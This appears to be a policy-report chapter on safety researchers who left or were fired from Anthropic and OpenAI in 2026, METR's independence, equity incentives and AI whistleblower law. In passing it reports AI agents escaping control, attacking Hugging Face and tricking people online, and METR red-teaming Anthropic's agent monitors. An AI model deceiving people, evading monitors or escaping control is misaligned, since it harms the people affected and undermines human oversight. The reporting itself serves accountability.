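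Wei and colleagues recommend stronger conflict-of-interest reviews and better pay and careers for regulators, so that fewer officials need to leave for industry. They also want governments to build their own technical expertise. This expertise would not stop people like Ball from moving, but governments would depend less on them, and on the companies that hire them, to understand the technology.

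## Safety researchers who left for outside bodies in 2026

Several safety researchers left AI companies in the autumn of 2026, and they explained their reasons far more fully than most who had left before them. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and David Robinson left OpenAI, both with a public warning, and it is unclear where either went next. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers. None of the six is known to have had the power to block a release.

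### Coxon's warning

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had already tried moving to a rival. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on developing AI responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. His post had over 115 million views by the next day.

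He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer gained anything from talking up the company's value. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for producing no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and for proposing no law. The criticism is fair where it concerns Anthropic's conduct. Outsiders can't check whether the company behaved irresponsibly from Coxon's word alone, and a forum in Bovens's sense would need particular decisions to ask about.

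Two Anthropic researchers soon supported his other claim, that people building the technology think it could end humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men. They were giving personal views, not speaking for Anthropic, and the 10% figure is Hubinger's judgement rather than a measurement. Still, a company's head of alignment research rarely agrees publicly with someone who has just resigned in protest.

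### Benton's move to METR

Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. He had planned to write about it later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to write at once. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck, since Anthropic's own models had tricked people on the internet.

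He was more specific than Coxon about what should change. His main worry was that outsiders can't see what happens inside the companies, so one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He made four demands:

- Companies should disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself.
- They should face stricter requirements to report safety incidents and near-misses.
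- Their safety frameworks should meet a minimum standard.
- Independent assessors should check whether they do.

Benton would be content to hold progress at its current pace, at least at first. He noted that companies could be sued under competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves together. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. The company does not appear to have replied to him publicly, but it already does part of what he asks by publishing risk reports and letting METR review some of them.

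### Robinson and the limits of rules

爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026) (roughly, "A resignation letter from an OpenAI veteran") reports that Robinson led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. He resigned after three and a half years, which he said made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. The framework had outlasted three heads of preparedness before he left.

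In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson argued that the problem was OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted the kind of care people take in running a nuclear power station, and thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for it (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). A week later he repeated the criticism on American public radio, in an interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*,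 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. This does not answer Robinson's criticism that the company keeps strengthening its safeguards after things go wrong. OpenAI's record in the weeks before the essay partly supports each side. It delayed much of its work on Astra in August, but released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical.

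Robinson's argument is also a reason not to read too much into written frameworks. When Brundage defended the staged release of GPT-2, he treated gradual deployment as a form of caution. It was cautious when a failure meant some unpleasant text, but finding problems after release is a much worse plan if a failure can mean agents breaking into another company.

### The three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said in its first statement that an investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information by going outside company procedures. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) said some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

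A week later the researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They also urged the company to keep its promises to let in outside safety monitors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.

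ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained further. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI open to monitoring, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

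OpenAI answered the next day that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared.

Without that fact, outsiders can't decide between the two accounts. A company that invites investigators in hasn't agreed to let its staff tell them everything, and it would be reluctant to invite them again if it couldn't control what they saw. But if the three gave METR information that it needed to understand the attack, OpenAI punished them for making its own investigation work. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, sensibly argued that researchers shouldn't be free to reveal any technical secret they like, but that whether such a drastic step was justified depends heavily on the type of information.

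OpenAI could describe the type of information without revealing the information itself. The board's independent Safety and Security Committee could also ask to see the evidence and publish a conclusion, but it is not known to have done either. Whether the law protects staff who speak to an outside evaluator depends on what they disclose and to whom.

Coxon, Benton and Robinson left and then spoke out publicly. The three dismissed researchers say they were still working from inside, through contacts the company had set up. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports a warning of a "chilling" effect, which therefore concerns people who stay. The prediction comes from people with a grievance, but it is reasonable, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably avoid all such conversations.

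### Bengio's case for leaving

On the day of the open letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies altogether. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". The argument has five main premises:

1. The companies are building increasingly capable systems that nobody knows how to control, and AI agents have already escaped control. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
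2. Shareholders, profit and competition keep the companies racing. Safety work inside them does not slow the race enough, and it can conflict with their main goal, which is to ship the next model.
3. No company or country is ready to build such AI safely, so a company can't justify racing by saying that someone else would do it worse.
4. Government regulation will not arrive in time, even though the companies ask for it.
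5. Researchers can develop safe AI outside the companies, and those who are trying lack time and people.

The first premise has a lot of support inside the companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bengio told the United Nations Security Council the same month that the companies admit the danger but offer no convincing technical solution (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave the Council very similar speeches. In his letter, Bengio treats this as a reason to distrust them, because they have not acted like people who believe they have a choice.

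The fifth premise is harder to accept. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. But its success would not stop a company from losing control of a less carefully built system unless companies adopted LawZero's methods or governments required them to. Bengio does not expect governments to do much in time. As LawZero's founder, he also has an interest in persuading researchers to leave.

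The letter is most persuasive when Bengio describes his own self-deception. He admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because they threatened work he loved. He also grants that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public, but he asks them to consider honestly whether those reasons are why they stay.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

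The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite choice 11 months earlier. He left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied the risks of AI since 2019, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) works through the objections to his move.

He agrees with Bengio about the danger. He thinks technology like Anthropic's has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He accepts that Anthropic could cause the disaster. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and supports efforts to prevent it.

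Carlsmith's argument for going anyway starts with the particular job. He thought that models that will soon exceed people in many areas need good instructions, that he was well suited to writing them, and that Anthropic was the best place to do it. He considered the work worth trying, though he gives some weight to the objection that the worst danger comes from a model that ignores its instructions, however good they are.

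Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even considering its part in speeding up the AI race, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He argues that a company at the frontier, unlike outsiders, can develop sound ways to test for danger, share credible evidence of what it finds, and support regulation from a position that lawmakers take seriously. He says his decision doesn't depend on this judgement, because a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm overall. He thinks some people he knows are doing so at companies worse than Anthropic.

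Some want safety-minded people to focus on slowing AI down. He replies that a pause mainly provides time for research on making AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. People inside a company can also help bring about restraint, for instance by documenting the danger.

He accepts that too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic, that his move makes this worse, and that working every day among colleagues who share a view may change his own. He decided to take shares in the company for now, after a reader objected that people who judge safety shouldn't stand to lose money by advising caution. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs approval to write about his work there but can publish freely on everything else, as long as he speaks only for himself. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will count that as a strong reason to leave. Few people who join an AI company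 publish such a condition in advance, and outsiders can hold him to it.

### Where they disagree

The two essays share a view of the risk and differ over what one person's job does to it.

The easiest of their disagreements to test is whether staff can influence a company from inside. Carlsmith expects staff can improve how a frontier company behaves, while Bengio thinks commercial pressure defeats them. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team too little computing power, and three months after Carlsmith arrived, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. But OpenAI's danger tests also led it to delay Astra, and Hubinger's blunt statement is the kind of credible evidence from insiders that Carlsmith hoped for. Staff seem to have most influence when a company has already written down what it must do after a bad test result, and least when they ask for resources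 or a slower pace.

Bengio's point about safety staff helping the race is stronger than it may first appear, because much safety research makes a model more useful as well as less dangerous. A Claude that follows good instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic adds to the race but thinks its benefits are larger. Neither has a way to measure those benefits against the contribution to the race, so this is a matter of judgement.

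The last disagreement is about who would take over if a researcher or company stopped. Benton described former colleagues who feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says the companies are in the same trap, as Bakalar and Clark had. Bengio rejects this reasoning because every company can use it at the same time, as can the United States and China, and they can't all be the safest. Carlsmith prefers a world with Anthropic to one without it.

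For an individual researcher, the argument about replacement can support either staying or leaving. If someone equally good would take over the job, the researcher gains little by staying and does little damage by leaving. If nobody could, leaving does more damage, but by Hirschman's reasoning the threat to leave also gives the researcher more influence. The number of people who leave matters too, because a company can replace one safety researcher within months but could not replace several hundred. A letter to a whole profession therefore makes more sense as an attempt to start a mass departure than as career advice for one person.

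Someone at OpenAI who shares Carlsmith's view could also join Anthropic, as Leike did. Bengio sees little difference between the companies, and Coxon, who had worked at both, criticised both. Benton's choice avoids part of this dispute because it can be justified even if inside work is useful, as long as outside checking is scarcer. METR, which tests the models of several of the largest AI companies, lists about 25 technical staff below its leadership on its website. One more person who knows how such a company works probably makes more difference there than on a large safety team.

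In July, more than 1,200 employees had spoken up without leaving their jobs by signing an open letter that asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary from the next day, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Signing it was safer than Coxon's post or Korbak's conversations with METR. The letter was also easier for the companies to accept, because it asked the government to act and did not commit them to slowing down on their own.

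### METR's independence

METR has become one of the most important outside reviewers of Anthropic's claims about safety. In March 2026 it published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. It has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research.

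Former company staff can make such reviews sharper because they know which internal records exist, how teams really use a test, and where the wording of a risk report obscures an argument. An outsider may not know what to ask for. Knowing what is missing matters even more when an evaluator has little access. For example, METR's forerunner did not have access to the final version of GPT-4 when it tested the model before its release in 2023, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

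METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies, through access to their models. Losing that access would hurt METR's work but would not close the organisation, whereas DeepMind could end its health reviewers' work by reorganising.

Its published rule is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Disclosure lets readers give a judgement less weight, but it doesn't correct any bias in the judgement. The summary on the organisation's website sets no limit on shareholdings, no cooling-off period and no rule on when staff must stand aside, though it refers readers to a fuller policy.

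Benton's case shows why those details matter. The March reviews came out while he was still at Anthropic, so his move can't have influenced them. If he worked on a later one, he might have to judge a team led by his former manager. He might be too kind to old friends, or too harsh because he has explained in public why he left. He does not say in his post whether he owns Anthropic shares. Owning them would give him a reason to go easy on the company. He may also know of a weakness that Anthropic has not disclosed to METR and be bound to keep it secret.

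The simplest remedy is for former staff to take no part in reviews of their old employer for a year or two and to sell their shares in it. METR would lose only some of the benefit of hiring them, because someone who understands Anthropic's monitoring can ask good questions about Google's. Brundage's plan for auditors includes a similar waiting period.

Confidentiality limits METR more than its staff's careers do. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy for what METR receives from companies and others, from public to information that only a few staff may see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning for METR's first report on the danger of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies. METR wrote each company a private report, then needed the companies' approval to publish non-public evidence. The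 companies could therefore withhold facts behind METR's conclusions, though they could not write the conclusions themselves.

Like the auditors Brundage proposes, METR can't impose consequences itself. It also relies on employees who are willing to talk. Its secrecy rules reassure the companies, but they can't protect an employee whose employer later decides they told METR too much. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI's dismissals could weaken METR's future investigations there even if METR keeps the same formal access.

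### What the companies did afterwards

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced a change of policy in response to the exits. Both had already acted on the danger the leavers described. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the two companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, and OpenAI's slowdown dates from August. Those measures followed attacks by AI agents, so they can't be attributed to the departures of Coxon, Benton and Robinson.

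Later steps are harder to attribute. Anthropic's planned policy on the pace of AI development fits Benton's request and the July letter equally well. In late September, OpenAI decided to scrap a model called Astra 6.1. Transformer, which published Bengio's letter, thought the decision looked right but shouldn't be OpenAI's to make. The decision came three weeks after Coxon's post and before the Robinson essay, and no public evidence connects it to either.

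The exits had a clearer effect on public attention. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and described it as different from the others partly because serving staff had backed it. Attention can lead to consequences if a legislature or regulator takes up the matter, but it did not make Anthropic or OpenAI publish the records that would settle the disputes. Anthropic has not released evidence that answers Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, though the charge was too general to answer easily. OpenAI faces narrower questions from Robinson and the dismissed researchers about how much time it allows for safety work before a launch and what kind of information the three shared. It has replied with statements about its commitment and its trust in its staff, including the defence of the dismissals covered in CBS News' *OpenAI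 defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

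## Pay, contracts and whistleblower law

Coxon gave up a batch of shares to warn the public about Anthropic and OpenAI. Few people who disagree with their employer face such a stark choice, but pay, contracts and the law affect whether they object, move to a rival or leave without saying anything.

### How shares reward staying

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, Rogelberg reported. At a successful AI company the equity can easily be worth more than the salary. It usually vests (becomes the employee's property) in instalments over about four years. Someone who resigns keeps what has vested and loses the rest. Companies often add new grants along the way, so employees nearly always have some equity that has not yet vested.

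An expected stock-market listing makes waiting more attractive. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Once the company is listed, they can sell freely at a public price, normally after a delay of some months. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, noted in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about listing within a year or two, which would pay their employees much sooner than a younger company could. A listing also gives staff a reason to keep quiet, because a damaging disclosure could lower the value of their own and their colleagues' shares.

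Rivals can outbid these incentives. Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large grants that recipients can cash in within months, according to Kahn and Goldman. Employers also pay to keep staff. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that some leading OpenAI researchers could earn over $10 million a year. To stop people joining Sutskever's new company, OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity.

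Those figures are for the most sought-after researchers, and ethics and policy staff probably earn much less. The figures are still a reason to be careful when judging why staff move. When several researchers left Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026, some of them for OpenAI, a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". That is one anonymous opinion, but it could also apply to some safety staff who have changed companies.

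### What it costs to resign six months early

Suppose a safety lead at a private AI company has lost confidence in its leaders. The figures here are invented. The lead earns $500,000 a year and has a grant of $4 million in shares, which vest in four yearly instalments of $1 million. Two instalments have vested, and the other two are due in six and 18 months.

A non-profit that tests AI models offers the lead $200,000 a year and no shares. A rival company offers the current salary, a signing bonus of $600,000 and a new grant of $6 million, of which $1.5 million vests after a year. Over the next 18 months, the choices pay as follows:

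| Choice | Salary and bonus | Shares that vest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $750,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,750,000 |
| Join the non-profit now | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Wait six months, then join the non-profit | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,450,000 |
| Join the rival now | $1,350,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,850,000 |

A lead who leaves for the non-profit today forfeits $2 million in shares. Waiting six months would let half of those shares vest and, with the company's higher salary, leave the lead $1.15 million better off. The lead therefore has a strong reason to avoid an argument that might end in dismissal before the vesting date.

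With the rival's offer, the lead would make $100,000 more by leaving at once than by staying, and would have another $4.5 million of shares still to vest. The lead can therefore afford to join a competitor, but would lose $2.45 million by joining an organisation that checks such companies.

If the current employer then goes public and its shares double in value, staying pays $4.75 million, which is $1.9 million more than the rival's offer unless the rival's shares rise too. Waiting six months before joining the non-profit becomes worth $2.15 million. These figures exclude tax and any further grants, and a private company's shares may end up worth much less than their stated value.

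### OpenAI's exit agreements

Most companies let employees who resign keep their vested shares, but until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included a threat to take those shares away.

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that month. Departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company, or risk losing their vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide. OpenAI could also reportedly exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged, leaving them with shares they could not sell.

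Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million.

Altman apologised within days. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". But a second Vox report, covered in Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024), showed his signature on equity documents from April 2023. Gizmodo adds that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and a former head of personnel had reportedly signed such provisions too. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives sign many papers without reading every line, but that would still mean no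 top executive had checked terms that governed most of what employees owned.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it didn't need to if people signed. This limits what outsiders can conclude from earlier departures, because someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 without complaint may have been content or may have been protecting their shares.

OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement to CNBC, reproduced in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, and Bloomberg said it applied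 to a majority of former staff.

The press forced this change. In Bovens's terms, journalists were the forum and bad publicity was the consequence. In July 2024 whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. One of its rules forbids companies from hindering people who want to report possible securities violations to it, including through confidentiality agreements. The commission is not publicly known to have penalised OpenAI. Even if it did, the rule would do little for someone worried about biological weapons, because it protects reports about matters such as misleading investors.

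OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and the terms it withdrew do not seem to have returned. The old clause therefore probably does not explain why Bakalar and Heidecke, who both left in 2026, have stayed silent. They could have signed individual agreements, as people in any industry do, but there is no evidence either way.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as one of a series of complaints that followed Leike's resignation.

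The letter made four requests of AI companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested money or shares.
2. Set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
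4. Do not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first request by withdrawing its exit terms. California has since enacted part of the second, but left out the independent organisation. The third depends on what managers tolerate, and Robinson's essay and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 suggest the company's staff still disagree about it.

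Companies have more reason to resist the fourth request than the others. An employee who decides that the other routes have failed may be wrong, and publishing a model's weaknesses cannot be undone. The letter's safeguards were that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and publish only as a last resort, but a company would still have to trust its employees to judge when that point had come. A regulator with technical staff who answered quickly would remove much of the need for publication.

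### What a mover may carry to a new job

A noncompete clause bars a person from working for a rival for a set period. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses for employees since 1872, and since 2024 its law has treated them as void even if the employee signed in another state. Most of the moves described above were between companies based there. Leike could start at Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Scandinaro could move from Anthropic to OpenAI.

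British courts will enforce a noncompete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than necessary. Google DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly held some AI researchers to clauses of six to 12 months. Nolan writes that they receive their normal salary during this time but have no work to do. AI changes so quickly that after a year away a researcher's knowledge may be out of date, and the rival company may have filled the job it offered.

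By Hirschman's reasoning, noncompete clauses weaken employees' objections as well as preventing moves, because an employer has less to fear from someone who can't join a competitor for a year. But they also slow the loss of experienced staff, giving a company time to find successors. They may also make non-profits more attractive, since an organisation like METR doesn't compete with DeepMind for customers, though that depends on how broadly the company drafts and applies the clause.

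Confidentiality duties matter more to most staff who change employers in California. An employee can take general skills, experience and anything published to a new job, but not documents, unreleased models or trade secrets. Leike's plan for supervising advanced AI was public, so Anthropic could use it openly. A preparedness researcher who knows that a former employer's safeguards fail against a particular trick is in a harder position, because the new employer might have the same weakness but passing on the details could breach confidentiality. The researcher can suggest testing for a general type of attack, but has to judge what counts as general knowledge and what is still secret.

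The same duty of confidentiality limits what former staff can tell the public. Coxon's critics wanted specific examples of misconduct at Anthropic, but those are the details an employee is most likely to have promised not to reveal. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. A company has a fair claim to protect its technical methods, but a ban on saying that it puts products before safety mainly protects its reputation.

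### Who can report what, and to whom

Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts. They protect a limited set of people, who must report particular kinds of problem to particular recipients:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law, now including SB 53 | A government body, or someone in the company who can act |
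| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if legal; violations of SB 53 | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similar employee who can investigate |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A superior or a public body |
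| European Union directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and others with a working link to the company | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, now including the AI Act | The company, a public authority and, in some cases, the public |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill (not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific dangers | A superior, a regulator, the US attorney general or Congress |

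SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, helps whistleblowers most by turning companies' promises into legal duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee can now report a company for failing to follow its framework, hiding a critical safety incident or making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

If such a law had existed in 2024, it might have protected members of the Superalignment team who told the state that OpenAI's account of its computing pledge was misleading. They would have had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the account was materially misleading and concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI's failure to provide the promised computing power might not have been enough on its own, because the pledge was not part of the company's safety framework.

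The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is much narrower. The danger must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from an AI model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. Harm to chatbot users in distress, Vallone's subject at OpenAI, would not qualify, and OpenAI's own framework does not cover it either. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts California with New York, where a serious danger to even one person can be enough.

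Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. They find the law unclear. SB 53 would probably not have helped unless the employee could reasonably expect damage above the law's threshold, and an employee can't be expected to predict how much damage a runaway agent will do.

It is also unclear who counts as responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees who work on AI safety are likely to qualify, but that courts might limit the term to part of the safety team. An engineer who found a danger by chance might then be protected only if the company had broken a law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow coverage to late amendments. Contractors have no protection, although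 AI companies often use them to attack models in search of weaknesses.

Neither Californian rule clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. METR is a private organisation, so a researcher who gives it confidential material without permission would have a weak claim under SB 53, even if the material revealed a catastrophic risk. Korbak's case is different if, as he says, talking to METR was his job.

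### The internal channel and the penalties

SB 53 also requires each large frontier developer to run a channel for its safety staff to report dangers anonymously. Each month, the company must tell anyone who reported a concern what it is doing about it. Each quarter, it must send its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). In 2025, OpenAI dropped the preparedness team's monthly report to the board, so the quarterly summary restores one regular source of safety information for its directors, though it covers only reported concerns.

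Anonymity may not protect staff well. A detailed concern about one test could narrow the possible writers to five people, and the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who wrote it. The law also doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel, so a company's own lawyers could do so, though their duty is to the company.

Under SB 53, an employee punished for making a report can sue the company for damages and ask a court to order the retaliation to stop. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without it. The state can also fine the company $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. That amount is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the deterrent comes almost entirely from lawsuits and embarrassment.

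The law addresses contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreement. Under the text FindLaw publishes, a frontier developer may not make a contract that prevents its covered employees from making protected reports. The law doesn't ban non-disparagement clauses as such, so a company could still try to forbid general criticism in an interview.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. The Act affects whistleblowers mainly by creating more duties whose violation they can report. The state's general labour law already protects people who report dangers that are not illegal, so an OpenAI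 contractor in New York City may have better protection than an OpenAI employee in San Francisco who does not work on safety.

The EU adopted a whistleblower directive in 2019, and each member state has put it into national law. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety and data protection, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, before the directive expressly covered the Act.

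The people protected by EU law include job applicants, contractors and shareholders, as well as colleagues or relatives who could be punished for someone else's report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California should have protected relatives too, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Under the EU law, a person who reports a breach may also go public if the authorities fail to act within a few months, or immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public. This is similar to the fourth request in the "right to warn" letter. The EU law's weakness is that a report generally has to concern a breach of EU law, so a danger that lawmakers have not foreseen may not be covered.

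### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would give private-sector AI staff a federal right to report a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that has applied to government employees for decades. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Staff who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights.

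Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, examines weaknesses in its drafting in detail, with the aim of strengthening it. One weakness is the wording that protects warnings about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employer could point to any response, however feeble, and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill also omits people at independent evaluators, who work for neither the AI company nor one of its contractors in the ordinary sense. A METR researcher who saw that a company had hidden a bad test result might have no claim against it.

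The courts have also not settled whether someone who wins a retaliation case can recover equity that had not yet vested. If the imaginary safety lead lost six months' pay, double back pay would come to $500,000, but the shares due to vest at the end of those six months were worth $1 million. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

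Proving the reason for a dismissal is often the hardest part of a retaliation case. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, an employee in her position would only have to show that a protected report contributed to the decision. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employee is punished within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. That would help honest whistleblowers, but it would also give some protection to people who report a concern because they expect to be dismissed for something else.

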